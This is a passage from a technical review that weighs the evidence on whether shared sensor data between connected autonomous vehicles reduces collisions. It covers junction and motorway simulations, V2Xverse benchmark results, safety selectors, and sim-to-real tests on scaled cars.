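episodes. A fall from 10% to 2% needs about 130, and a fall from 10% to 5% about 430. Halving a 2% rate takes 2,300 episodes, and halving a 0.1% rate takes 47,000. The better the baseline drives, the more testing it takes to show that sharing improves on it. Researchers therefore build dangerous scenes, which keep the numbers manageable but exaggerate how often sharing would matter.

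### When laser points go missing

Real LiDAR loses some returns, for example from dark or wet surfaces. Parada and colleagues imitated this at the junction by deleting 10% to 40% of the laser points and running the trained sharing policy on the rest. Losing up to 20% of the points made little difference. Between 20% and 30% loss, the collision rate rose about five-fold, which would put it at roughly 10% or 11%.

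They conclude that sharing does worse than independent learning when LiDAR points are missing. The comparison is unfair, though, because the 10.43% for the independent cars appears to come from tests with complete LiDAR data. Those cars depend entirely on their own laser points, so missing points might harm them at least as much. A fair test would delete the same share of points for both systems.

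The sudden rise is still a warning, because the policy was trained on cleaner data than it was tested on. Deleting points at random during training is an easy fix and would probably raise the threshold.

### Changing only the data

Hamilton's main experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison of a learned policy with more and less shared data. A simulated car on a two-lane motorway learnt when to accelerate, brake and change lanes. The control version received the speed and distance of the vehicles immediately around it. The other version also received the speed and distance of the next vehicles ahead, up to 800 m away. Both versions used the same learning algorithm, reward and 500 test episodes.

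The extra data had no measurable effect on safety. The 95% interval for the collision rate was 1.1% to 5.5% without the extra data and 1.2% to 5.3% with it, and average speeds were 14.8 and 14.6 m/s respectively (about 53 km/h). The car with more data varied its speed less, except when traffic flowed steadily.

This null result does not rule out a real benefit, because the intervals are wide enough to include true rates of 4% and 2%. The control car already had data about every vehicle it could directly hit, so the experiment tests only whether additional shared data help on an open road. On such a road, the car in front usually reacts to whatever is ahead of it, which gives the car behind some warning, whereas a crossing car hidden behind trees gives none.

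*Multi-Agent Connected Autonomous Driving with Infrastructure Perception* (Marsillach, Bonasera and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with roadside sensors. The share of routes completed without a collision improved by only 0.43%, to 99%, while average speed rose by 13% and trips became 11% shorter. If about 98.6% of routes were already free of collisions, sharing had few crashes left to prevent. Confirming a difference that small would take about 10,000 routes per system. The cars seem to have used most of the extra information to drive faster.

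Sharing has a much larger effect in scenes with a hidden hazard. In *VAST* (2026), the same planner, which does not use reinforcement learning, collided in 39 of 50 runs at blind junctions without shared positions and in 20 of 50 with them. Near misses, in which the time-to-collision fell below a threshold without a crash, rose from 7 to 28. Only about two of the 50 runs with sharing had neither a crash nor a near miss, so sharing mostly turned crashes into near misses, which the collision rate alone does not show.

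*SwarmDrive* (2026) describes an extension of this design that keeps one planner and varies only the communication: no radio link, a link with 25 ms of delay and 8% packet loss, or a faster link with 5 ms of delay and 1.2% loss. The middle setting helps a builder judge whether an ordinary radio would provide most of the benefit.

Recent work on learned junction crossing has not isolated the effect of sharing in this way. Fan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained CAVs to choose between stopping and going at a junction without traffic lights in *SIGN-MAPPO*. A roadside unit broadcasts the positions and speeds of human-driven cars, and the CAVs exchange their own positions, speeds and intentions. The system had a collision rate of 0.10% and completed 97.53% of crossings.

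Fan and colleagues tested the effect of removing the prediction of human drivers' intentions and the exchange of the CAVs' intentions, and found that both helped. But the broadcasts and the exchange of positions stayed on throughout, so these tests don't measure how many collisions the shared sensor data prevent. That would require a comparison with a policy trained without the roadside unit, using only what each car can detect itself.

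### Collision figures from other kinds of cooperation

Some well-known results concern cars that cooperate without sharing what they sense. In *RACE*, Yuan, Tasik and colleagues (2020) reported 65% fewer collisions than with an earlier method. Each car senses its surroundings with its own range finders, which reach 200 m in every direction. Cars with more computing power train a policy and send its network weights to the others, and a receiving car adopts them if they have earned a higher average reward than its own.

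The tests took place in TORCS, a racing simulator, with up to three learning cars among ten ordinary ones on a single track. The 65% figure covers collisions during training, when crashes are harmless. With one, two or three learning cars, the system eventually reached zero collisions. Sharing weights seems to have sped up learning, which is useful, but faster learning is little evidence of how safely the trained cars drive.

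The comparison has other weaknesses. The earlier method came from research on small robots and used a different learning algorithm, so the 65% doesn't isolate even the effect of sharing weights. Yuan and colleagues also observed that their cars learnt to leave the track to avoid hitting another vehicle. The collision count omits these departures, which could be crashes on a real road.

Pan and colleagues compared ways of controlling cars that merge onto a motorway. They varied the share of CAVs from 0% to 100% and the traffic from 300 to 900 vehicles an hour, and ran each combination ten times for five simulated hours. In the heaviest traffic, 10.5% of merges ended in a conflict when every driver was human. With only CAVs, the collision rate depended on the controller:

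- fixed rules: 5.2%
- reinforcement learning without cooperation: 4%
- trust and game theory without learning: about 3.2%
- the proposed system, which combines all three ideas: 2.5%

Ten five-hour runs at 900 vehicles an hour, with a fifth of them on the ramp, contain about 9,000 merges. If the rates are per merge, the difference between 4% and 2.5% is far too large to be chance. Trips were also shorter with the proposed system, taking 700 s compared with 780 s under fixed rules.

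These figures compare controllers, though, and none of the comparisons was run with and without shared data. Collisions fall as the proportion of CAVs rises, but this doesn't isolate the effect of sharing either, because each additional CAV also replaces a simulated human driver. The simulated collision rates of several per cent per merge are also much higher than those on real motorways, so only the relative differences are informative.

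Pan and colleagues tested versions of their system with different parts included, but the results are hard to interpret. The column labeled as the "reduction" in collisions probably shows collision rates instead. Its values fall from 2.1 to 1.2 as they add parts, which would make the full system the worst if these were reductions, and they describe 1.2% as the full system's collision rate. But that doesn't match the 2.5% from the main test in heavy traffic, and they don't explain the difference.

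A US government-funded report has a similar gap. Dong, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Development of AI-based and control-based systems for safe and efficient operations*, simulated an aggressive human driver who cuts in front of a CAV. Their controller, which uses optimisation instead of learning, brakes first. If braking is not enough, the CAV changes lane while connected human-driven cars make room for it.

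With braking alone, the CAV avoided a crash in fewer than 40% of cases when the gap was under 7 m. Adding a lane change raised the success rate above 60% in the hardest case and above 90% in the others. This improvement came from the lane change rather than from sharing, because the cars were connected in both versions. Connection should also help, since a following car that brakes at the same moment lets the CAV brake harder without being hit from behind. Simulating a following car that reacted a second late would have measured that benefit. The controller also assumed it could reliably predict the aggressive driver's path, which is optimistic.

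The report's other relevant chapter covers the learned lane-changing policy described earlier and gives no collision rates.

| Study | What it compared | Collision result | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parada and colleagues | Learning with shared LiDAR features and a common reward, against independent learning | 2.12% against 10.43% at a junction; 3.07% against 12.15% at a summit | The whole package helps in these two scenes; the part due to shared sensing is unknown |
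| Hamilton | The same learner and reward, with and without data on vehicles farther ahead | 1.2–5.3% against 1.1–5.5% | No large benefit from extra data on an open motorway |
| Marsillach and colleagues | CAVs with roadside perception | Collision-free routes up 0.43%, to 99% | Higher speed; too few crashes to judge safety |
| *VAST* | The same planner, without reinforcement learning, with and without shared positions | 20 of 50 runs against 39 of 50 | Shared data can prevent crashes at blind junctions, though many become near misses |
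| Fan and colleagues | A learned system with and without intentions | 0.10% for the full system | The value of intentions, with shared positions always on |
| Yuan and colleagues | Cars that share network weights, against a method from robotics | 65% fewer during training | Faster learning |
| Pan and colleagues | Four merging controllers at different shares of CAVs | 2.5% to 5.2% with only CAVs in heavy traffic | Which controller merges most safely |
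| Dong and colleagues, 2022 report | Braking alone, against braking plus a lane change | Over 90% of crashes avoided in most cases | The value of a second manoeuvre among connected cars |

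## Comparing reinforcement learning with other planners that use shared data

Parada and colleagues gave shared data only to policies trained with reinforcement learning, so their tests cannot show whether other kinds of planner would use the data equally well. Other teams have since given shared data to planners that don't use reinforcement learning, and some tested the same planner with and without the data.

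### How the alternatives work

A conventional planner takes a list of detected objects, predicts where each one will move and chooses a path and speed that avoid them. Shared sensing adds objects to the list, and nothing needs retraining. Toyota's *CooperDrive* plans from shared object lists this way.

Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert driver. In simulation, the expert is often a program with access to the exact position of every road user, while the network must learn to make the same choices from sensor data. *COOPERNAUT* (2022), the source of the radio limits given earlier, was an early imitation learning system that used shared data. Each car combined its neighbours' LiDAR features with its own, and a network turned the result into driving decisions. Because such a network can drift into situations the expert never encountered, the researchers also collected demonstrations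 of how to correct its mistakes. They used three traffic scenes with blocked views, where the outcome depended on the shared data.

End-to-end driving models use a single network to turn sensor data into a planned path. Most that use shared data learn by imitation, and several recent ones include a vision-language model, which processes images and text together.

Reinforcement learning can also refine a planner that has already learnt by imitation. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *SCORP* that collisions are so rare in recordings of human driving that imitation alone provides little guidance on avoiding them. Their planner is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it has a joint plan for all the cars. To refine the planner, they generate a group of plans for the same scene, run them in a simulator, and train the model to make the plans that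 score above the group's average more likely.

The usual version of this method subtracts the group's average score from each plan's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This exaggerates small differences when the plans are nearly equal. Scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 become −1.7 for the worst plan and +0.6 for the others. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.81 and 0.81 become the same values, so a trivial difference affects training as much as a large one. Bai and colleagues therefore filter the groups and change the scaling according to how much the scores vary.

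In simulations based on recorded traffic, SCORP beat other planners by 10% to 28% on the main safety measures and by 2% to 7% on efficiency. These gains include the effect of its different network as well as its refinement with reinforcement learning. The simulations also didn't test shared sensing, because a cloud computer plans for every car and receives every vehicle's position as input.

### The V2Xverse benchmark

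Most of these comparisons use a closed-loop test, in which the car's own actions change what happens next. *Towards Collaborative Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents V2Xverse, a platform for such tests built on the CARLA simulator. It has 67 test routes averaging 412 m, with 24 types of scenario, and can simulate late messages and pose errors.

The main measure is the driving score, which is route completion (the percentage of the route that the car covers) multiplied by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation. A car that finishes its route with an infraction score of 0.6 gets 60 points, and so does a car that drives perfectly but stops permanently after 60% of the route. The driving score is therefore hard to interpret without the collision rate.

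V2Xverse can supply shared data from other cars or from roadside units, and many of its published results use roadside units. In the tests for *CoSel*, the simulator placed a unit 12 m ahead of the car, on the right-hand side of the road and 7.5 m up. Real roads don't have a roadside unit just ahead of every car. Another CAV would provide a much less reliable view, since it helps only if it happens to be in the right place.

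CoDriving, the system that Liu and colleagues released with V2Xverse, sends the car only the features it needs near its planned path. Its driving score was 62.49% higher than that of a leading single-car system, and it hit pedestrians 53.50% less often. But the two systems differed in both their planners and their data. *Defer to Plan* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists driving scores of 77.15 for CoDriving and 47.48 for TCP, a single-car planner trained by imitation. CoDriving's score is again 62.49% higher, so TCP was presumably the single-car system.

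The ranking of TCP and CoDriving reversed in the tests for *CoSel*, which ran the released versions of both systems on 85 combinations of route and scenario. TCP scored 66.7 and CoDriving scored 59.1. A version of CoDriving without sharing scored 55.8, so shared data added only about 3 points. Scores from separate papers are therefore not comparable, even when both papers use V2Xverse.

### End-to-end models with shared data

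Sharing made a bigger difference in *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its model, AURORA, combines data from the car's cameras with data from a roadside camera, and scored 76.02 with the roadside data and 52.09 without it. Route completion rose only from 94% to 98%, so most of the gain came from fewer infractions. The test routes favour sharing because they include large vehicles that block the view and roadside units close to each staged hazard. AURORA needs about 39 Mbps from the roadside unit, more than five times what C-V2X can carry.

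The choice of planner mattered almost as much as the data. Xu and colleagues tested three ways of generating the planned path with the same roadside data, which scored 56.98, 66.21 and 76.02. The lowest score was only 5 points above AURORA's score without sharing. Another cooperative model, UniV2X, scored 33.76 even with roadside data.

Li and colleagues' model keeps the car's data and the roadside data separate until the planning stage, so that it can weight them differently in each scene. It scored 79.72 against CoDriving's 77.15 on the 67 routes. The 2.6-point gap is weak evidence that it is the better planner, because paired comparisons on the 85-scenario version of the benchmark have had an uncertainty of 7 or 8 points either way.

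Roadside data arriving 600 ms late reportedly increased the error in the planned path by only 2.3%. The small increase could mean that the model copes well with delay or that it makes little use of the roadside data. The test compared planned paths with recorded ones, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

In *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026), two cars run the same kind of driving model and exchange part of its internal state, with no retraining. With the largest exchange, the cars' driving scores rose from 27 and 26 to 35 and 33. Sharing the model's full internal state caused a new kind of error, in which a car braked for a hazard in the other car's lane when its own was clear. Chen and colleagues reduced this error by sending data from only the first tenth of the network's layers.

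The 430 ms delay depends on a fast link. Each message in that setup is about 4.9 MB, which would take more than 5 seconds to send over C-V2X. A smaller model needed only 103 kB per message, which would take about a tenth of a second.

### Using shared data to choose between a planner's options

*CoSel* leaves the planner alone and uses shared data only to check its output. The planner receives data from the car's own cameras and produces a set of candidate paths and speeds. A separate network takes detections from the car, roadside units and other CAVs, and predicts up to six possible futures for each object over the next 4 seconds. A selector then calculates the probability that each candidate is safe:

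P = product over all objects of [ (1 − e) + e·s ]

Here e is the probability that the object exists, and s is the probability that the car avoids the object if it exists. The selector keeps the planner's first choice if P is at least 0.7. Otherwise it normally switches to the most similar candidate that meets this threshold.

Suppose a roadside unit reports a car behind a lorry, with e = 0.9, and the network predicts a 50% chance that the car will pull out. If holding speed is safe only when the car stays put, P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, which fails. If slowing gently is safe in 80% of the predicted futures, P is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, which passes. The check allows a 30% predicted risk, but the predictions overstate the danger, and a predicted risk of 30% corresponded to a real risk of about 20%. The selector also repeats the check every 0.2 seconds.

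This design followed failed attempts to feed roadside data into the planner itself. A planner trained with the roadside data scored 6.7 points lower than one without it, though their training schedules also differed. The training data may explain the lower score. The car's own sensors had a view of the cause on 97.7% of the 7,158 occasions when the expert braked, and the training data contained no sustained case of the expert braking for something ahead that only the roadside unit could detect. Copying this expert therefore gives a network no incentive to learn to use the roadside data.

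The predictor is easier to train. The researchers deleted some of the car's own detections from the recordings so that only another source reported the object, and they could still use the object's recorded movement as the correct answer.

| System on the 85 V2Xverse scenarios | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | 57.6 |
| Planner with the selector, using the car's own detections | 62.9 |
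| Planner with the selector, using roadside detections as well | 70.7 |

Of the 13.1 points gained, 5.3 came from adding a safety check and 7.8 from the shared data. The 95% interval for the gain from shared data is 0.3 to 15.5 points, so the benefit of sharing could be small. Some of that gain came from the car getting stuck or running out of time on fewer routes, down from 28 to 18. When only the roadside unit had reported a danger, the car's own sensors usually confirmed it later, after a median of 1.4 s. At the benchmark's speed limit of 29 km/h, the car covers about 11 m in that time.

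The full system still had about six collisions per kilometre, compared with 19 for CoDriving. TCP scored 66.7 with no shared data, only 4 points less than the full system, but it got stuck or ran out of time on 41 routes.

A second test used 72 short scenarios. In 40 of them, a pedestrian steps out from behind a kiosk or parked vehicle. With the car's own sensors working normally, CoSel collided in 17 scenarios and CoDriving in 19. The researchers then removed every pedestrian from the car's camera images and LiDAR points, so that only the roadside unit could report them. CoSel's collisions rose to 19 and CoDriving's to 32. The planner alone collided in 50 scenarios, and CoSel without roadside data in 51.

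Both systems received roadside data, so the gap between 19 and 32 comes from how they used it. CoDriving apparently relied mostly on its own sensors. The mask is harsher than a real blocked view, in which the pedestrian eventually appears, and none of the systems had trained for it. Messages in the test also arrived instantly and contained no position errors.

Several CAVs can use the selector together by sharing their detections, their plans and an agreed crossing order. In 46 simulated multi-car scenarios with 175 CAVs, the planner alone had about 7 collisions with other vehicles per 100 CAVs. Adding the selector without these messages raised the rate to 12 per 100 (21 CAVs), while CoSel with the messages reduced it from the planner's 7 to about 5 per 100 (8 CAVs).

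### Warnings and needless braking

A car could score well in staged emergencies by braking whenever a scene looks dangerous. *LANTERN* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) checks for this with 120 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair have the same layout, but only one contains a hazard, such as a pedestrian behind a large vehicle or a car on the wrong side of the road. The pair scores zero if the car collides, commits a traffic violation, gets stuck or brakes needlessly on the hazard-free route.

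The car receives a written warning, for example that a pedestrian at a given position is about to enter its lane. The hazard begins to move at most 2 seconds after the warning starts, unless the car is waiting at a junction, so the car cannot avoid the test by stopping early. The warning ends when the car's front camera has a clear view of the hazard.

With warnings, the same trained model scored 75.5 instead of 34.6, and its collisions fell from 41.7% of hazard routes to none. The gain was largest for hidden pedestrians (80.9 points) and smallest for giving way to cross traffic on a right turn (3.7 points), where the other vehicles were often already in view. Warnings helped the original model much less, as it had not been trained to respond to them. Its score rose from 32.2 to 43.1, and it still collided on 28.3% of the hazard routes.

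Zhang and colleagues tested communication by removing the warnings from a model that had trained with them, which could exaggerate the warnings' value. Reassuringly, the original model scored about the same without warnings. A stronger baseline would have trained on the same hazards without any warnings, since it might have learnt to slow down near parked lorries.

The car braked needlessly on only 1.7% of the hazard-free routes, so it was not braking just because a scene looked familiar. Because these routes also contained no warnings, they do not test how the car would respond to a false one. False or outdated reports are a realistic problem for shared sensing, and a third version of each route, with a warning but no hazard, would test how the car handles them.

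Liu and colleagues generated the warnings from the simulator's own data, so no sender had to detect anything. A 2 m error in the reported position raised the collision rate only to 3.4%, but rewording the warning raised it to 25.7%. A standard message with fixed fields, such as ETSI's object list, would avoid the wording problem.

### Slowing down where the view is blocked

A car can also avoid hidden hazards without sharing anything, by driving slowly enough to stop within its view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that does this. The planner looks for the most efficient plan assuming that nothing will appear, but accepts only plans that leave the car able to stop safely if something does. To check this, it keeps track of everywhere a hidden vehicle could be.

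A simulation compared three versions of the planner in a car approaching the brow of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. The first ignored hidden vehicles and couldn't stop in time for a stationary car beyond the brow. The second added a last-moment safety check. With it, the car avoided the crash but also braked hard when the road was empty, then sped up and had to slow again. The third planned for the short view from the start, and the car slowed smoothly.

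The delay can be estimated from their settings. With a 0.2 s reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², a car with 15 m of clear view can travel at up to 41 km/h, compared with the target of 54 km/h. The car loses about one second for every 50 m of road with such a short view. A report that the road is clear for another 11 m would let it travel at the target speed. Compared with a planner like this, shared sensing at the brow of a hill would save time rather than prevent crashes.

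Pedestrians are harder to plan for. In the hardest of *CoSel*'s step-out scenarios, the pedestrian entered the car's lane about 1 s after coming into view. To be sure of stopping within that second, a car with a 0.3 s reaction time and 6 m/s² braking would have to pass every parked van at 15 km/h or less. Few passengers would accept that, so a practical planner takes some risk, and a warning from another vehicle could prevent collisions.

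Nyberg and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the car detects everything in its line of sight and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. Their simulation covers only vehicles ahead in the same lane. Still, a planner like theirs would be a much better baseline than the single-car planners in the CoSel, AURORA and LANTERN tests, which were trained on demonstrations and have no explicit rule for unseen space.

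### The case for reinforcement learning

A planner can benefit from shared data without reinforcement learning, as CoSel, AURORA and LANTERN's model did. The stronger argument for reinforcement learning is that it produces its own experience. A policy that trains at a blind junction will crash into hidden cars many times and can learn which messages would have prevented the crashes. CoSel could not learn this from its recordings.

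Imitation learning can also teach a planner to respond to hazards if someone builds the right examples. LANTERN's training set has 1,631 sequences with a hazard and 1,641 without, and an expert program with access to the simulator's data supplied the correct responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these examples, but it requires a reward whose weights determine how much risk the car accepts.

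Reinforcement learning also trains a planner on the consequences of its driving, which imitation doesn't measure. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the model whose planned paths were closest to the expert's had an average error of 1.03 m but a driving score of only 49.26. AURORA had a larger error, 1.60 m, but scored 76.02. Refining an imitation-trained planner with reinforcement learning, as SCORP does, could correct this mismatch without the planner having to learn basic driving from scratch.

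Reinforcement learning may be most useful when several CAVs have to cooperate, since recordings of human drivers contain no examples of cars exchanging plans by radio. CoSel coordinates cars with a hand-written rule that the car due to arrive first goes first, but the rule needs several exceptions for cars that get stuck. A trained policy might coordinate cars more smoothly, though it could fail when an unfamiliar number of cars meet.

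An explicit selector is easier to inspect and maintain. CoSel can log which object contributed most to each safety intervention and which source reported it, so an engineer can trace needless braking to a faulty roadside unit. Engineers can also add a source that reports objects in the same format without changing the planner. A policy such as Parada and colleagues', which takes another network's features as input, has neither advantage.

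The V2Xverse results above include no policy trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, so there is no direct measurement of which approach prevents more collisions. A useful test would run a refined planner and a CoSel-style selector on the same routes with the same object lists, and compare both with a baseline planner that slows when its view is blocked. Until then, a builder who already has a working planner has good reason to start with the selector, because it needs no cooperative driving demonstrations or reward.

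## Moving a trained policy to real vehicles

Almost all the collision rates so far come from simulators. According to Delavari and colleagues, the overwhelming majority of driving studies that use deep reinforcement learning are done entirely in simulation. Policies often drive worse on real hardware than in simulation, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

### Where the gap comes from

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes two main causes. The first is the policy's input. Many policies trained in CARLA receive a complete, error-free overhead map of the road from the simulator. A real car has to build that map from noisy sensors with blocked views, and shared sensing adds the other car's sensor noise and pose errors.

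The second cause is that the same command produces different motion in vehicles with different steering, brakes and tyre grip. Suppose a policy was trained with brakes that deliver 6 m/s², but the real car's brakes deliver only 4.8 m/s². From 50 km/h, with the 0.5 s reaction time used earlier, the real car needs 27 m to stop instead of 23 m. It is still doing 22 km/h at the point where the simulated car would have stopped. The two causes compound each other, because unfamiliar input leads to poor actions, which the real vehicle then carries out differently.

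CAVs add radio delay. Smith and colleagues measured 10 to 20 ms between their model cars over Wi-Fi, and put the delay in production V2X networks at 50 to 200 ms. Data can be older than these delays because cars send messages at intervals. Their model cars sent only five a second, so the latest message was more than 200 ms old just before the next one arrived.

Human drivers are probably the hardest part to simulate, because driver models leave out much of what real people do. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) describes a rig in which a person wearing a virtual-reality headset drives a car inside CARLA, so researchers can observe how people respond to a CAV without endangering anyone. But people who know they cannot be hurt may take more risks than they would on a road.

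### Training for the differences

The most common remedy is domain randomisation. The simulator changes its settings from episode to episode, for example the tyre grip, the sensor noise or the brake delay, in the hope that the real car falls somewhere within the range. Robust training instead prepares the policy for the worst case in that range. If J(π, δ) is the expected reward of policy π under disturbance δ, the two methods maximise different things:

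- domain randomisation: the average of J(π, δ) over all δ
- robust training: the minimum of J(π, δ) over all δ

Suppose one policy crashes in 1% of episodes on dry roads and 9% on wet roads, and another crashes in 3% on both. If a tenth of the training episodes are wet, the first policy crashes in 1.8% of episodes on average and the second in 3%. Domain randomisation favours the first policy because its average crash rate is lower, while robust training favours the second because its worst-case rate is lower. Robust training somewhat reduces performance in ordinary conditions, and training for too wide a range of conditions can make the policy too cautious to be useful.

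Training with random noise and training against an adversary have both worked on small cars. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reviews a test at a model roundabout, where a policy trained with random noise had 5% shorter travel times than one trained without it. A later policy, trained against an adversary that chose the disturbances, did better still.

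*DriveZero* (2026) used extensive randomisation to train a policy for full-size cars. The training also included recorded output from real onboard perception, which exposed the policy to realistic errors. The policy then drove a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. The demonstration is impressive, but the paper reports no collision rate for it, and the cars used only their own sensors.

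Another remedy is to run the simulation on board the real car. The policy drives a virtual car with the physics it trained on, and a separate controller makes the real car follow the virtual car's path. *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports only small deviations between the two cars. *MILER* (2026) used the same idea to drive two vehicles a total of 17.3 km without human intervention, at up to 33.6 km/h, on a 3 km test track with obstacles, hairpin bends and off-road sections. The method still depends on the real car being physically able to follow the virtual one, which it cannot do if a wet road makes its stopping distance longer than the virtual car's.

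Huang and colleagues reduced both differences without retraining on real data. They converted camera images into the simulator's map format and translated the policy's actions into physical commands for their vehicle, which took about 30 minutes of calibration. A policy trained in CARLA then drove a full-size Ford van through car-following, obstacle-avoidance and stop-sign tests, using only the van's own sensors.

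Shared sensor input is easiest to convert from simulation to real vehicles when cars exchange object lists, because a simulator can produce lists in the same format as a real detector and add realistic errors. A policy that takes LiDAR features, such as Parada and colleagues', must also handle the differences between simulated and real laser returns.

### Mixing real vehicles with virtual traffic

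In mixed-reality tests, a real car drives on an empty track among simulated traffic. The simulator receives the real car's position and sends back virtual cars, which software adds to the car's sensor data. A crash with a virtual car causes no damage, so testers can stage dangerous encounters.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a real car among virtual vehicles at the Mcity test track. Over multiple laps, the car had a variety of crashes with the virtual vehicles, consistent with the simulation results. *TeLL-Drive* (2025) used a similar setup for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

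Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, extended the idea to connected vehicles, with five small robots driving among seven virtual cars in CARLA. Their controller is a safety shield whose settings are adjusted by a neural network, which they trained by minimising a loss instead of by reinforcement learning. After training in simulation, they fine-tuned the controller with data from just two episodes on the mixed fleet, which brought its training loss back to the level in simulation. Every vehicle in groups of 5, 10 and 12 then reached its destination without a collision. With hand-tuned settings for the same kind of shield, only 50% to 77% of vehicles did, so a shield that is safe in theory can still perform badly on hardware.

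Motion-capture cameras supplied the robots' positions, and the simulator generated their LiDAR and camera data, so the test covered real motion and wireless communication but not real perception. Mixed-reality tests of shared sensing generally have this weakness, because a virtual lorry cannot block a real laser beam.

*A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) feeds real messages into a simulated copy of the track. Two of its three real vehicles exchanged object lists, and the third broadcast only its own position. The link worked end to end, but the perception scores came from the simulated copy because the real cars could not be synchronised with it exactly.

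### Collisions on scaled cars

Scaled cars make it affordable to test several learned vehicles together. In *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab*, Beerwerth, Xu and colleagues (2026) used 1:18 scale cars, each 22 cm long, to measure the gap between simulation and real driving. They trained three policies with MAPPO on a simulated junction with four cars, then tested each with three cars on a larger map that included a motorway loop and ramps. They moved the policies to the real cars without any further training ("zero-shot").

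The step between the simulator and the real cars was a digital twin, a more realistic simulation fitted to recordings of those cars. It includes sensor errors, delays and the controller that steers the cars along a planned path. Each environment had 27 runs of 18 seconds.

| Measure | Simulation | Digital twin | Real cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions between cars per 100 m | 0.37 | 2.10 | 4.49 |
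| Distance driven outside the lane per 100 m | 46 m | 39 m | 41 m |
| Average speed | 0.76 m/s | 0.77 m/s | 0.73 m/s |

Collisions rose about 12-fold from simulation to real cars. The speeds and run times imply roughly 4 collisions in simulation and nearly 50 on the track. Not all of this rise comes from moving to real cars, because the first simulation applied the policy's actions directly, while the twin and the real cars passed them through the path-following controller. Only the rise from 2.10 collisions per 100 m in the twin to 4.49 on the real cars compares the same control system. If the 27 runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for that difference is about −0.2 to 5.0 collisions per 100 m, so its size is very uncertain.

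The policies were also weak even in simulation, where the cars left their lanes for almost half the distance. One possible reason is that Beerwerth and colleagues reused each batch of data 30 times, while Yu and colleagues recommend at most 10 for hard tasks. Early trials with five real cars had frequent collisions and needed repeated manual resets, so the team limited the benchmark to three cars.

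The benchmark does not test shared sensing either. A ceiling camera located every car, and the policies ran on a separate computer with access to all the positions, so no car could be hidden from them.

Smith and colleagues came closer to a test of shared sensing. Their one-tenth-scale cars carried LiDAR, a depth camera and an onboard computer, and shared positions, speeds and detected obstacles by Wi-Fi. They trained the policy in CARLA with the shield and delayed messages described earlier, and added a second network that estimates the worst outcome if the observations are wrong. On a miniature three-lane highway, the cars had these collisions:

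| System | No obstacles | One obstacle | Two obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, trained with varying delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without V2V messages | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the shield | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with domain randomisation instead | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The cars without messages also took 7% to 9% longer to finish. The results suggest that the shield matters more than the messages, and that training on measured delays may work better than adding general noise. In the simulated tests with a fixed delay, the domain-randomised policy also had 10 collisions, compared with 2 for the full system. That policy apparently ran without the shield, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

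These counts are weak evidence. Smith and colleagues don't state how many cars drove, how fast, or how many trials each number covers. Every collision count on their second track, a two-lane oval, is identical to the count on the first, across eight systems and three obstacle levels. This would be very unlikely in separate physical trials, and they don't explain it. They also ran different scenes in simulation and on hardware, so the drop in performance between the two is unknown.

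In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to avoid oncoming race cars, then tested it on a single one-tenth-scale car that used only its own LiDAR. At a model junction, another car approached from the right, head-on or from the left, with ten trials of each at 1 m/s.

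| Controller | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimisation | 70% avoided | 10% | 60% |
| Policy trained among oncoming cars | 80% | 60% | 70% |

The differences for side approaches amount to one trial each, so only the head-on gain deserves much attention. Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute that gain to how quickly the policy computes an action, which takes 0.2 ms compared with 13.2 ms for the conventional controller. But if both cars were moving at 1 m/s, they would close by only 2.6 cm in the extra 13 ms. The conventional controller's simplified vehicle model seems a likelier explanation.

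Even the learned policy crashed in two or three of every ten side approaches, and its field of view may be part of the reason. Its input covers 45° to each side of straight ahead. When two cars are on a collision course at right angles and equal speeds, each stays 45° off the other's heading, on the edge of that view. A faster crossing car would be outside it. Another vehicle's data could cover that blind area, but nobody has run this test with and without sharing.

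### What scaled cars leave out

Small cars stop in far fewer car lengths than real ones. At 0.73 m/s, Beerwerth and colleagues' cars can stop in about 5 cm, a quarter of a car length, by braking at their limit of 5 m/s². A full-size car braking at 6 m/s² from 50 km/h needs 16 m, or more than three car lengths. The small cars would have to drive at about 2.8 m/s to need as many car lengths, but they typically stay below 2 m/s. A policy that passes a scaled test could therefore brake too late on a road.

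*Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a 1:15-scale site with smart roadside equipment. It cites experiments in which scaled vehicles behaved much like full-size ones under certain scaling laws. These laws require ratios such as braking distance to car length to be the same at both scales, so testers should check these ratios before relying on a result.

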